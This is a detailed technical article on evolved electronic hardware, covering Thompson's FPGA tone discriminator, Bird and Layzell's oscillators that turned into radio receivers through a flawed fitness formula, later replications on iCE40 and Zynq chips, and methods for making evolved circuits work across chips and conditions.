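The final circuit seems to use a refined form of the same trick. Thompson and Layzell saw similar pairs of oscillations inside part A. In simulation, they could reproduce how parts B and C turn the difference into a steady output, but not the difference itself. Part A starts from a slightly different state after a long pulse than after a short one, even though every gate has been at the same logic value in both cases.

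They guessed that an unknown parasitic capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. The resulting voltage drift could affect how the oscillation starts when the input falls, even if it didn't change any gate's output. They said they could not be sure. They had ruled out circuit activity, including glitches and the beating of two frequencies. They had also ruled out metastability, in which a circuit hovers between 0 and 1 before settling, and self-heating, in which the chip's own warmth would act as the timer.

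Thompson's temperature measurements fit the guess fairly well. The leakage current in a silicon chip roughly doubles with every 10 °C. If a leaking charge set the timing, warming the chip from 31.2 to 43.0 °C would make the timer about 2.3 times as fast and move the upper edge of the middle band from 4.5 kHz to about 10.2 kHz. Cooling it to 23.5 °C would move the lower edge from 1.6 kHz to about 0.94 kHz. The actual tones were 10.4 and 1.04 kHz, so errors should begin at about these temperatures, as they did. Gate delays fit less well. In chips of that period, they changed by only a few percent over this range. They also grew longer with heat, which would have moved the band down instead of up. The evidence is circumstantial, since nobody measured the leakage and feedback can magnify small changes in odd ways.

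### What the grey cells were doing

In their 1999 analysis, Thompson and Layzell concluded that the grey cells fine-tune the delays on the connections from part A to parts B and C, a more modest role than their reputation suggests. These delays are crucial because B and C have to detect a difference that appears within 100 nanoseconds. All the grey cells are part of the path of these signals or next to it. When Thompson and Layzell varied the delays in simulation, the effect resembled that of interfering with the grey cells on the chip.

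This would also explain the cell at the bottom right. Its computed result was not used, but two active signals ran through it, so changing its state could plausibly have altered their timing. Thompson and Layzell did not establish how a grey cell changes the delay of a nearby signal. The effect could still come from the power supply, electromagnetic coupling, or a simple change in the electrical load on a wire.

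After the analysis, Thompson and Layzell considered sudden changes in the circuit's behaviour highly unlikely, even in the long term. Every high half-cycle forces the gates back into a fixed state, so an irregularity in one cycle has little chance of building up over thousands of others. However, the reset acts on the logic, whereas the timer was some unidentified physical property of the chip. If that property drifted as the chip aged, the dividing line between the tones could move, as it did with temperature.

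### How the story changed in the retelling

Popular accounts exaggerated how mysterious the grey cells were and how fragile the circuit was. Thompson's 32 cells are all those that he could not clamp, so they include the grey ones. Davidson, however, wrote in 1997 that 32 cells were essential, that "a further five" had no route to the output, and that the circuit stopped working when Thompson disconnected them. Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) gave a total of 37, probably by adding Davidson's two numbers. Science Frontiers (1998), in a digest of an article in *Science*, correctly includes the grey cells in the 32.

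Damn Interesting also states that disabling any one of the five cells destroyed the chip's ability to tell the tones apart. Thompson reported severe damage for only one of them, and stray pulses or a small delay for those in the top-left corner. The 2007 article names magnetic flux as the most likely cause. Thompson had mentioned electromagnetic coupling as one possibility, along with the supply wiring, but a 1999 analysis had already explained the grey cells through signal delays.

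Thompson and Layzell reported that the circuit performed worse on other chips, but many people also remember it failing completely anywhere else. In a post that links to the Damn Interesting article, palordrolap (2025) recalls that swapping the chip for a supposedly identical one made the whole system fail. The article says only that the circuit "did not work reliably" on other chips, which fairly describes the reported result. Moving the circuit to another part of its own chip reduced its performance by about 7%, and moving a related circuit made almost no difference.

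## Evolved oscillators that used nearby radio signals and the test equipment

The tone circuit was hard to analyse partly because a probe can reach only the pins around the edge of an FPGA. Layzell built a test board, the evolvable motherboard, on which an experimenter can measure almost any point of an evolved circuit and choose what components it contains. The best-known circuit from this board was supposed to generate a signal but instead picked one up from the air.

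### The evolvable motherboard and the oscillator task

The core of the board is a triangular matrix of wires, 48 by 48, with about 1,500 electronic switches. Up to six plug-in boards connect to the matrix by eight wires each. The plug-in boards can hold transistors, amplifiers or whole integrated circuits. A candidate's string determines which switches are on, and a host PC can set all of them in less than a millisecond. Layzell put the number of possible circuits at 10⁴²⁰.

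The switches are semiconductor devices, so they become part of the circuit. A closed switch behaves like a resistor of about 50 ohms, with a little capacitance and inductance. In one of Layzell's first runs, the search tripled the score of a poor hand-made logic gate, mainly by closing several switches in parallel to lower the resistance between a transistor and 0 volts.

Bird and Layzell (2002), in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe a harder task: producing a 25 kHz oscillation from ten transistors without capacitors. In a conventional oscillator, a capacitor discharging through a resistor sets the timing, and lower frequencies need more resistance or capacitance. Large capacitors are difficult to make on a chip, so manufacturers usually add them externally, at some cost. Thompson's tone circuit had suggested that a search could find parasitic effects to set the timing instead.

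### The fitness formula

For each candidate, the PC set the switches, waited 5 milliseconds for the instruments to settle, and took 20 readings at intervals of 100 microseconds. The readings covered 2 milliseconds, or 50 cycles at the target frequency of 25 kHz. Readings this far apart would misrepresent a waveform at that frequency, so a converter first turned the frequency into a steady voltage that the PC could read. The converter responded only to signals above 10 millivolts.

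The score was

$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz},\\[2ex] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz}. \end{cases}$$

Here *f* is the output frequency averaged over the 20 readings, not the true performance that *f* stood for earlier. The other terms work as follows:

- *a* is the average amplitude of the output, whatever its shape.
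- The bracket rewards closeness to the target. It rises from 0 at zero frequency to 25,000 at 25 kHz, then falls back to 0 at 50 kHz.
- *f*ₘᵢₙ/*f*ₘₐₓ compares the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. It is 1 if they all agree and approaches 0 as they spread out.
- *k* is the converter's scale factor. The converter gave 3 volts at 25 kHz, so *k* is 3/25,000 volts per hertz and the whole second term can't exceed 3.
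- The 60 Hz limit prevents mains hum, which is at 50 Hz in Britain, from counting as oscillation.

So the experimenters had anticipated one signal from outside the circuit. Even then, a circuit that amplified the hum still earned *a*.

Layzell included *a* because the search could not get started without it. Logic gates connected in a loop will usually oscillate, but transistors oscillate only if their voltages and currents are within narrow ranges. Random wiring almost never achieves this. Layzell confirmed the problem in preliminary experiments that rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of genuine oscillation. He therefore rewarded any output, even noise. This is a sensible first step because an oscillator is essentially an amplifier that feeds some of its output back to its input.

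The next table applies the formula to three circuits. The readings are invented, and *a* is assumed to be in volts, like the second term.

| Circuit | *a* | Average *f* | Lowest and highest *f* | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True oscillator | 0.10 V | 24,900 Hz | 24,800 and 25,000 Hz | 3.06 |
| Noise amplifier | 0.05 V | 20,000 Hz | 5,000 and 40,000 Hz | 0.35 |
| Receiver of a steady outside signal | 0.03 V | 24,500 Hz | 24,000 and 25,000 Hz | 2.85 |

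For the receiver, the frequency ratio is 0.96 and the bracket is 24,500, which *k* converts to 2.94. The second term is therefore 0.96 × 2.94 = 2.82, and the amplitude adds 0.03.

A silent circuit scores 0, so the noise amplifier beats it and has more offspring. The receiver scores far higher than the noise amplifier and comes within 7% of the true oscillator. If the population doesn't contain a true oscillator yet, the receiver ranks first. Its signal might drift to 15 kHz ten milliseconds later, but the test has finished by then.

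The amplitude term probably also made receivers more likely. It filled the population with strong amplifiers, and one with an exposed input is most of what a radio receiver needs.

### Ten oscillators and some radios

Ten of 20 runs produced a circuit that oscillated within 1% of the target frequency at an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. According to Bird and Layzell, these were the first oscillators evolved in real hardware to reach their target frequencies. Retellings often omit these successful circuits. For example, *Radio emerges from the electronic soup* (Graham-Rowe, 2002) presents the radio as the result of the experiment.

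Nobody knows exactly how the successful oscillators worked. Measurements on a typical one showed that it did not use beating, the method Thompson's simulated oscillator relied on. The team also simulated the circuits with all the parasitic capacitance they expected on the board, but the simulated circuits did not oscillate. The switches were almost certainly involved, but an experimenter can probe only the two ends of a switch, not the circuitry around it inside the chip.

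Some other circuits scored highly, but an oscilloscope showed that their outputs were only 10 to 50 millivolts and fluctuated rapidly in frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and that the signals happened to be steady enough over 2 milliseconds to earn a good score.

The copper tracks of the printed circuit board served as the receiver's aerial. Graham-Rowe reports that, after exhaustive testing, the researchers identified one long track as the aerial. The signal in such a track is very weak, and an ordinary connection to the rest of the circuit would drain it away. In these circuits the track led to an open switch, whose impedance of at least 100 megaohms let almost no current through, so the transistors could amplify the small voltage on the track.

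The team confirmed the high input impedance with a test. When somebody brought a hand close to one of these boards, the output voltage often rose and stayed high while the hand was there. It fell if the person was earthed. A circuit with a low-impedance input would hardly respond to a nearby hand.

The hand test is good evidence that the circuits had an input exposed to nearby electric fields, but weaker evidence about the source of the signal, since many of the non-oscillating circuits responded in the same way. A direct test would be to switch off the PCs one by one, or put the board in a metal enclosure, and see whether the output disappears. The 2002 paper reports no such test and says only that "it seems" that some circuits had amplified radio signals. The explanation still fits everything the team observed, including the low amplitude and the wandering frequency. Bird told Graham-Rowe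 that there was "probably one sudden key mutation" that made reception possible. The team could have looked for it among the circuit's ancestors, as Thompson and Layzell did with the tone circuit.

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes the radio in a collection of surprising results from machine learning. It classifies the radio as a case in which the search exploited a weakness in the environment and the objective may have been sound. This is only partly right, because the PCs and the copper tracks were in the environment but the objective was also flawed. Its formula rewarded amplified noise, checked the frequency for just 2 milliseconds, and had no term for whether the circuit generated the signal itself.

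A longer measurement would have detected these particular radios by showing that their frequency wandered. Measuring only the best circuit of each generation for an extra second would add about 50 minutes to a run of 3,000 generations. But if some equipment in the laboratory had emitted a perfectly steady 25 kHz signal, a circuit that received it would have passed a test of any length, and only removing the source would have revealed that the circuit was a receiver.

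### The oscilloscope, the soldering iron and the switch order

The oscilloscope case came from an earlier experiment, which evolved a NOT gate, or inverter, rather than an oscillator. Layzell gave the search two transistors and rewarded the difference between a circuit's output voltages for inputs of 0 and 1. After about 2,500 generations, the best circuit scored around 133,000 out of a possible 140,000, and its output looked nearly perfect.

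However, the circuit made no use of the board's 0-volt line, without which it should not have worked. Current was reaching 0 volts through the oscilloscope that Layzell was using to watch the output. The oscilloscope's input resistance is high, at 10 megaohms, but it was low enough for this circuit. The circuit stopped working when Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, and Bird and Layzell report that it worked in a SPICE simulation with a resistor in the oscilloscope's place. Together, the two tests are convincing evidence that the circuit relied on the oscilloscope's resistance for its connection to 0 volts.

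The later oscillator experiments had some protection against current flowing through the test equipment. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003) includes a diagram of the rig with a unity-gain buffer, an amplifier that reproduces a voltage while drawing almost no current. Placing one between a circuit and an instrument largely prevents the instrument from acting as a current path.

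Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench from the mains. The laboratory had high-quality power supplies and extensive mains filtering, so the circuits were apparently sensitive to tiny disturbances in their supply voltage. They didn't need the iron to work, though, because when the team reloaded the circuit onto the board, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off.

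Reloading the circuit worked only if the PC set the switches in the same order as before. If the order changed, the circuit did not oscillate, even though the final settings were the same. Bird and Layzell suspected that the original sequence left some initial condition, such as an electric charge, that the circuit needed to start oscillating.

Two stable states in the circuit, one oscillating and one silent, would explain both observations. The original switching sequence would start it in the oscillating state, and a brief disturbance in the supply could push it into the silent one. This is an inference, since the paper doesn't describe a test for it. If it is right, the switch settings alone don't fully specify the design, and anyone who copies the circuit with soldered connections will need another way to start it.

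### Swapping the transistors

When the team replaced the transistors in an evolved oscillator with nominally identical ones, the output frequency changed by as much as 30%. A 25 kHz oscillator could therefore run anywhere from 17.5 to 32.5 kHz, although the goal had been accuracy within 1%.

Transistors of the same type can vary a great deal. Layzell's example is the BC109, whose current gain is typically 350 but ranges from 200 to 800. An engineer who knows the gain of a particular BC109 can build an amplifier around it with only two resistors, but the amplifier will fail with a different BC109. The standard design works with any gain above a minimum but needs about four times as many external components. A search that tests every candidate on the same ten transistors doesn't select for those extra components.

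Some evolved circuits are less sensitive. Layzell's NOT gate scored almost the same when he plugged in other transistor boards, even though it could not work without the oscilloscope. A NOT gate only has to switch between a high and a low voltage, but the frequency of an oscillator without a proper timing component can depend on every small property of its parts. *Evolution in Materio* describes similar oscillators that Huelsbergen and colleagues evolved on an FPGA. Their frequency also changed slightly when the experimenters moved the design to another chip.

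Jason Lohn, who led NASA's evolvable systems group, described another dependency on the test equipment in Salon's *When machines breed* (2004). Researchers sometimes evolved circuits on a rig with a faulty power wire, then repaired the wire and found that many of the most promising circuits no longer worked. Lohn gave no measurements.

In each of the Sussex cases, the score failed to penalize something and the laboratory happened to supply it. Different checks would expose them:

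| Case | What the score did not penalize | What the set-up supplied | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio | Relaying an outside signal that stayed steady for 2 ms | Emissions from PCs, copper tracks and an open switch | Shield the board or switch off nearby equipment |
| Oscilloscope | Sending current through a measuring instrument | A 10-megaohm path to 0 volts | Unplug each instrument and measure with a different one |
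| Soldering iron | Stopping after a small disturbance | A power supply that stayed quiet during the short tests | Switch nearby appliances on and off during a long test |
| Switch order | Starting only from one initial condition | The same switching sequence at every test | Load the winner in several random orders |
| Transistors | Relying on the properties of individual parts | The same ten transistors throughout | Replace them with others of the same type |

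### Whether the radio was a new kind of sensor

Bird and Layzell argued that the search had constructed a new sensor, so they did not regard the radio mainly as a failure. They argued that this process resembles biological evolution and that a simulation could not practically reproduce it.

Their biological example is the middle ear. One of the small bones that carry sound in mammals descends from a bone that supported the gills of fish and later their jaws. Its function changed because its existing physical properties happened to suit a new one. Similarly, Layzell put the tracks on his board to connect components, but they could also act as an aerial because any length of copper picks up radio waves.

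The argument against simulation is that a programmer simulating a sensor must specify which stimuli exist and how each one changes the sensor's state. Nobody can include everything, so programmers include what they think is relevant. A search inside such a program can select or combine the listed stimuli but can't add new ones. Bird and Layzell call a sensor novel when the device, rather than the experimenter, determines which disturbances in its surroundings become useful.

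Jon Bird and Paul Layzell name three conditions for a device to construct new sensors: it must exist in the physical world, its basic parts must have no fixed functions, and those parts must be sensitive to many kinds of stimulus. They knew of only one earlier device that met all three, an electrochemical "ear" that the cyberneticist Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958.

The practical half of the argument is convincing. Nobody simulating a ten-transistor oscillator would have included the emissions of the laboratory's PCs, and the team could not get its successful oscillators to work in simulation. But the paper also claims in places that only physical systems "can ever construct novel sensors" in this way, which doesn't follow. If a simulator computed the electromagnetic fields around the whole board and included realistic background signals, a search could discover that a track works as an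 aerial, even though the programmer had specified only the physics and the surroundings, not the use of the track. Such a simulation would take an enormous amount of computation, which is a practical obstacle.

The oscilloscope case is similar. A single resistor reproduced the effect in SPICE, so the physics was easy to simulate, but it was hard to know in advance that the model needed to include the oscilloscope.

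Bird and colleagues were more cautious a year later. They used Peter Cariani's taxonomy, which distinguishes devices that combine existing basic elements in new ways from devices that create new elements, and placed the radio in the second group. But they acknowledged that whether a purely computational process could also create new elements was "an undecided and controversial issue".

The radio meets Bird and Layzell's definition of a sensor because it converted radio waves into a voltage, and the search kept it because that voltage raised the score. But people usually expect a sensor to provide information about its surroundings. Pask trained his device to distinguish two tones, whereas the oscillator experiment didn't reward circuits for responding differently to different radio signals. Any signal near 25 kHz would have been enough. The experiment shows that a search can find a new physical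 input, but not that it can find a useful measurement.

Bird and Layzell hoped the approach would help engineers design sensors for robots. They accepted that circuits evolved this way "do not always generalise well", and that constraining the search to make the circuits easier to understand would also remove the chance of finding new sensors. To evolve a sensor for a robot, experimenters would at least have to reward the circuit for responding to something they care about and vary everything else in the room so that the circuit could not rely on it.

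## Repeating the experiments on modern chips

Xilinx discontinued the XC6200 series, which included Thompson's XC6216, shortly after he published the tone experiment. The series was unusual because Xilinx had documented what every configuration bit did. For about two decades afterward, hardly anyone evolved unclocked FPGA circuits by changing the configuration bits directly. Attempts to repeat the work began after outsiders deciphered the configuration format of another manufacturer's chip.

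### Why the work stopped

Experimenters need to know what a chip's configuration bits do, even though the genetic algorithm can run without that information. Thompson needed it to confine the search to one corner of the chip, keep the input and output in place, and draw the winning circuit's wiring. Most later manufacturers kept their configuration formats secret. According to the electronics magazine Elektor, large FPGAs often load their configuration from an external memory at every power-up, which exposes the design to copying.

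In *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021) argue that the research stopped because the XC6200 was no longer available. They reject the view, which they attribute to a 2018 review by Haddow and Tyrrell, that it stopped because the experiments were too hard to scale up and each circuit took too long to evaluate.

Both explanations are probably partly right. Secrecy was a serious obstacle, but perhaps not an absolute one. In *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022), Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan say only that secrecy made direct changes to the bitstream "complicated and error-prone". Researchers also had other reconfigurable hardware, such as transistor arrays, although Whitley and colleagues note that it was less widely available.

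Whitley and colleagues' figures give some support to the scaling explanation. Each logic block on their modern chip takes 864 configuration bits, so the 96 blocks they used would take 82,944, compared with 1,800 for Thompson's 100 cells. The team considered this search space far too large and reduced it before starting. Uploading each candidate took about 3.5 seconds.

### A chip with a known format

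The new chip was the iCE40, a cheap, low-power FPGA made by Lattice. In Project IceStorm, Claire Wolf and Mathias Lasser set out to reverse-engineer and document its bitstream, and they made their first public release in March 2015. According to the project's documentation, they chose the iCE40 for its small, regular architecture and its inexpensive development board.

Whitley and colleagues let each block receive signals only from its eight nearest neighbours, and from at most two at a time. They enabled one of the eight logic elements in each block and restricted it to a single Boolean function. Unlike Thompson's cells, these blocks could not pass a signal through unchanged. Like Thompson, the researchers used no clock.

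A random circuit on this chip usually scores zero, often because nothing reaches the output pin. The program therefore tried random circuits until one scored above zero, which typically took a few dozen tries. It then generated the initial population from that circuit.

The first task was to make the output voltage change as much as possible between successive readings. The score of the best of 50 circuits rose over 100 generations, with long periods of slow progress between sudden jumps. The team attributes the jumps to mutations that connect a group of blocks to the output. The group may already be useful, but it can't affect the score until it is connected.

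### An oscillator with an unsteady frequency

The second task was a version of Thompson's earlier millisecond oscillator, which should produce about 1,000 pulses a second. A microcontroller counted how many times the output rose through 2 volts in one second, and the score was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{|f_{\text{target}} - n|},$$

where *n* is the count. A circuit that missed the target by 100 pulses scored 0.01, and one that missed by a single pulse scored 1.

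The best score climbed to 25% of the maximum over 70 generations, then reached the maximum five generations later. If the maximum was 1, as the paper's graph suggests, this jump meant the error fell only from four pulses to one. When the team kept measuring the winning circuit, its frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz. A circuit this unsteady would rarely come within one pulse of the target, so its top score was probably a lucky count, and the final jump may not have reflected a better design.

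Whitley and colleagues suggest three causes for the instability: the small features of modern chips, the one-second test, and the steepness of the formula. The steepness is an unlikely cause because they used tournament selection, which normally depends only on which circuit in a group scored highest. Any formula that ranked the circuits by closeness to the target would have selected the same ones.

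The test is a more likely cause, because it counted the pulses without checking their spacing. 1,000 irregular pulses scored as well as 1,000 regular ones. The oscilloscope showed a steady high voltage with dips at irregular intervals. Layzell's formula for the 25 kHz oscillators would have penalized the irregularity, because it compared the lowest and highest frequency readings within each test.

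The team released its software as *BitstreamEvolution*, which can also combine the pulse count with a measure of how much the voltage varies. Whitley continued the work in a doctoral dissertation, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024).

### The same circuit on four chips

Whitley and colleagues tested how much nominally identical chips differ by loading a hand-built oscillator onto four of them. They connected the 96 blocks in a ring and made each block compute the AND of a signal with itself, which copies the signal, so the oscillation was presumably a pulse travelling around the ring. All four chips ran at their normal operating temperature in a room at 20 °C.

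| Chip | Frequency | Difference from chip 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.503 MHz | – |
| 2 | 9.912 MHz | +409 kHz (4.3%) |
| 3 | 9.538 MHz | +35 kHz (0.4%) |
| 4 | 9.365 MHz | −138 kHz (1.5%) |

(The differences here come from the frequencies in the paper's table. Its prose gives 148 kHz for chip 2 and 409 kHz for chip 4, which doesn't match.)

The ring's frequency depends on the total delay of 96 blocks, so differences between blocks partly cancel out. An evolved circuit that relies on a few particular blocks may be subject to larger differences.

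Different parts of one chip can also run at different speeds. For *Experiments on autonomous Boolean networks* (2013), Rosin, Rontani and colleagues built two ring oscillators of the same design on one Altera FPGA. Before they were coupled, the rings ran at 81.9 and 87.5 MHz, a difference of about 7%. The team attributes such differences to manufacturing imperfections, though in this case the compiler may also have wired the two rings differently.

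Whitley and colleagues then loaded the evolved oscillator onto three other chips. Two produced no measurable output. The third oscillated at about 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, which was roughly thirty times the intended frequency, and its signal was stronger than the original. By contrast, the hand-made ring's frequency had varied by less than 6% across the four chips.

Beating, the mechanism in Thompson's simulated oscillator, shows how a small difference between chips could have such a large effect. If a circuit contains two loops running at 9.503 MHz and 9.504 MHz, their pulses coincide 1,000 times a second. If the second loop is 0.3% faster on another chip, they coincide about 30,000 times a second. This is only an illustration, since nobody has traced how the evolved oscillator worked.

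The team also heated and cooled the original chip. At 62 °C the frequency rose by several orders of magnitude, and then the output dropped to 0 volts. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the chip produced no output for several minutes, until it had warmed to nearly its normal operating temperature. Both times, its usual behaviour resumed once it returned to its normal temperature.

Charge leakage, the best guess for the timer in Thompson's tone circuit, would not easily explain the heating result. If leakage doubles with every 10 °C, heating from 20 to 62 °C speeds it up about 18 times, far less than several orders of magnitude. The two temperatures were also much more extreme than those in Thompson's tests, and the paper doesn't say at what temperature the oscillator began to fail.

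These experiments show well that an evolved circuit can depend on its chip and its temperature, but they cover only one winning circuit from one task. Whitley and colleagues don't report trying other members of the population on the new chips or continuing evolution there, as Thompson did when he moved his circuit. Their results therefore don't show how hard it would be to adapt a population to a new chip.

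Because the chips differed, the team also could not save time by testing several candidates at once, one on each chip. A candidate's score would have depended partly on which chip it ran on.

### The tone discriminator on an iCE40

Fritzsch, Hoffmann and Bogdan repeated Thompson's best-known experiment by mapping the XC6200's structure onto the iCE40, and they evolved a working tone discriminator. This is the closest replication, and it shows that the task doesn't require the XC6216. Their abstract doesn't include the proportion of runs that succeeded or any result from a second chip. They also don't state there whether the new circuit times its input in the way that puzzled Thompson and Layzell.

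The abstract claims over 130 times more reconfigurations per second than earlier approaches. If the comparison is with Whitley and colleagues' 3.5 seconds per upload, an upload now takes about 27 milliseconds. The uploads for a run of 250,000 tests, the number Thompson needed, would then take less than two hours instead of ten days.

Part of the saving can come from shorter bitstreams, which the same three researchers describe in *Reduction of Bitstream Size for Low-Cost iCE40 FPGAs* (2022). The iCE40 clears its configuration memory before it loads a new circuit, so a program can leave out any row that contains only zeros. An evolved circuit uses a small part of the chip, so most of its rows are empty. Leaving them out, along with some smaller reductions, cut one evolved design from 135,180 bytes to 27,402. The researchers estimate that this would save more than 11 hours over 250,000 uploads.

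Faster uploads only partly address the scaling objection, because Thompson's five-second tests would still take two weeks in total. Shorter tests would save more time but would be more likely to miss unstable behaviour.

### Evolving the truth tables of unclocked networks

Norman-Tenazas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Using Evolutionary Computation to Optimize Task Performance of Unclocked, Recurrent Boolean Circuits*, avoided the bitstream by using a Xilinx Zynq chip, some of whose look-up tables can be updated in less than a microsecond while the chip is running. They wired 100 of these tables together at random, with feedback loops and no clock. The search changed only the truth tables, not the wiring. Each table has five inputs and therefore 32 bits, so a candidate is a string of 3,200 bits.

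The main task was to recognize handwritten digits from images that the team had reduced to 32 bits each. Ten of the tables were outputs, one per digit, and the network's answer was the digit whose output spent the most time at 1. The program scored each of 100 candidates on 2,000 images and bred the next generation from the best 20.

Before evolution, the team tried reservoir computing, the usual approach to such networks, which leaves the random network as it is and trains a conventional classifier on its outputs. This was right about 31% of the time. After 10,000 generations, accuracy was almost 60%, and the classifier added little. A conventional neural network could reach about 87% on the same reduced images. In limited tests with 500 tables, the team saw evolved circuits reach 70% or more.

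The whole run took several hours. Presenting 2,000 images takes 0.64 milliseconds, so presenting them for a million evaluations takes about eleven minutes. The team identifies the transfer of results to the host computer as a bottleneck. The scaling objection is much weaker here than it was for Thompson because the task is so fast.

In another task, the network had to repeat a sequence of bits with a delay of three steps, which it did perfectly in under 250 generations. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues attribute the memory to capacitance and signal delays in the hardware. They report no experiment that isolates the mechanism, but some dependence on timing seems unavoidable. Each bit lasted 0.16 microseconds, and the input didn't change when a bit was repeated. The network had no clock, so it had to rely on its own delays to track how long each bit lasted.

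Those delays vary between gates and between chips, so a network evolved on one board might well perform worse on another. Norman-Tenazas and colleagues report no test on a second board or at a different temperature. They show that the voltages inside a network differ slightly each time it receives the same input, but the evolved networks kept performing their tasks despite this variation.

Unclocked circuits can be predictable. Rosin and colleagues modelled their pairs of coupled ring oscillators with a few differential equations and fixed delays. The predicted switching times differed from the measured ones by less than a nanosecond on average, in a cycle of about 11 nanoseconds. But they had designed these circuits to have one simple rhythm, and an evolved circuit may depend on details that such a model omits.

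### Whether unconnected cells matter on other chips

Whitley and colleagues confirmed on a different make of chip that evolved circuits can depend on the device and the temperature. The evidence for grey cells, which affected Thompson's circuit despite having no route to its output, apparently still comes from that one circuit. Neither Whitley's team nor Norman-Tenazas's team reports clamping the cells of a finished circuit, so their results are not evidence for or against the effect.

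Whitley and colleagues' iCE40 experiments were also less likely to produce it. Thompson and Layzell concluded that the grey cells changed the delays of signals passing through or near them, and the iCE40 experiments did not allow signals to pass through a block. Cells could still have affected one another through the power supply. Each block also contained seven disabled logic elements, which Whitley and colleagues say may have helped or hindered the search.

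A clamping test would be quick on the Zynq chip, because filling a look-up table with all 0s or all 1s fixes its output. However, in a random network where every table has five inputs, nearly all the tables will have a route to one of the network's outputs. An experimenter looking for grey cells would have to include some tables whose outputs are connected to nothing, let their contents evolve with the rest, and then clamp them.

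## Making evolved hardware work across devices and conditions

Most of the searches described so far did not reward circuits for working on a second chip or at a higher temperature. Experimenters who need circuits that do can test every candidate in a range of conditions, forbid designs that depend on fine physical details, add noise and faults to the tests, or run the search again on each device. These remedies require very different amounts of effort, and the evidence for some of them is limited.

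### Testing every candidate on several chips

After the tone experiment, Thompson planned to score each candidate on about ten chips at once. He later did this with five chips, on a rig named the Evolvatron (Thompson, 1998, *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution*).

According to Gordon and Bentley, Thompson listed seven things that affected the tone circuit: temperature, power supply, manufacturing variation between chips, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the chip. The permitted range of each one defined the operating envelope. He then continued evolving the final population of the tone experiment on five FPGAs kept at the limits of the envelope. Gordon and Bentley report that "a level of robustness" evolved in four out of five cases. They don't explain whether a case is a chip or a separate run,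 or how the program combined the five scores.

Testing at the limits makes sense if performance changes smoothly between them. The tone circuit's dividing frequency rose steadily with temperature, so a version that worked both hot and cold would probably have worked at room temperature too. But the oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved sped up by several orders of magnitude when they heated it. A circuit like that could pass at both extremes and fail between them, so testing the winner at intermediate settings is also worthwhile.

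Five chips also can't cover every combination of limits. Even if each of the seven parameters had only two extremes, there would be 2⁷ = 128 combinations. Position has far more than two settings, since a 10 by 10 circuit fits on the XC6216's 64 by 64 grid in 3,025 places. Including every pair of extremes at least once takes far fewer chips, and it is useful because failures often result from two conditions combined. For example, gates on chips of that period were slowest when the chip was hot and the supply voltage was low. For seven two-valued parameters, six well-chosen combinations can cover every pair but five cannot, so a sixth chip would have been worth adding.

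The main drawback is the extra equipment, because each of the five chips needs its own power supply, temperature control and output measurement. Testing five chips in parallel takes no longer than testing one, but a single chip would have to run the five conditions one after another. Thompson's original run of 250,000 five-second tests would then take about 72 days instead of two weeks, not counting the time to heat and cool the chip. Every candidate runs on all the chips, so differences between chips don't distort the ranking, as they would have if Whitley and colleagues had tested a different candidate on each chip.

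### Mean and worst-case scores

The program needs a single score for each candidate in order to rank them. If *sᵢ(x)* is the score of design *x* in condition *i*, and there are *n* conditions, the two obvious choices are the mean and the minimum:

$$s_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i(x), \qquad s_{\text{worst}}(x) = \min_i\, s_i(x).$$

The choice can determine which design survives. In the invented example below, the specialist evolved on chip 1, and chip 5 is the hot one. A perfect score is 100.

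| Design | Chip 1 | Chip 2 | Chip 3 | Chip 4 | Chip 5 | Mean | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 99 | 95 | 94 | 96 | 60 | 88.8 | 60 |
| Generalist | 90 | 88 | 89 | 87 | 86 | 88.0 | 86 |

The specialist scores 9 points higher than the generalist on chip 1 alone and 0.8 points higher on the mean of all five chips, even though it is nearly useless when hot. Under rank selection, a lead of 0.8 points has the same effect as a lead of 9. The generalist would have the higher mean only if the specialist's score on chip 5 fell below 56. With worst-case scoring, the generalist ranks higher as soon as any of the specialist's scores falls below 86.

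The mean also depends on how many tests of each kind the experimenter includes. If a second hot chip were added, and each design scored the same on it as on chip 5, the means would become 84.0 for the specialist and 87.7 for the generalist. The ranking would reverse, even though nobody had learned anything new about either circuit. The worst-case scores would stay the same.

If every unit sold has to work, the worst-case score is closer to the true performance *f* than the mean is. But early in a run, the worst-case score can fail to separate partly working circuits from useless ones. A circuit that scores 10 on one chip and 0 on the other four has a worst-case score of 0, the same as a circuit that does nothing. Its mean is 2, so selection based on the mean can still favor it. A single damaged chip can also lower every candidate's worst-case score. A sensible compromise is to start with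 the mean and switch to the worst case once some candidates work at least partly on every chip.

Worst-case scoring allows the program to skip some tests when they run in sequence. *Automated synthesis of resilient and tamper evident analog circuits* (2010) describes a search for robust low-pass filters that skips evaluations of a candidate that cannot survive into the next generation. This shortcut suits worst-case scoring because further tests can lower the minimum score but never raise it. If the specialist is tested first on the hot chip and scores 60 but needs 80 to survive, the program can discard it after one test instead of five.

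### A clock that the search could ignore

*Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design* (Thompson and Layzell, 2000) reported a similar experiment. As Gordon and Bentley describe it, the program again tested candidates under a range of conditions from the operating envelope, but the circuit also received a 6 MHz clock signal, which evolution could use or ignore.

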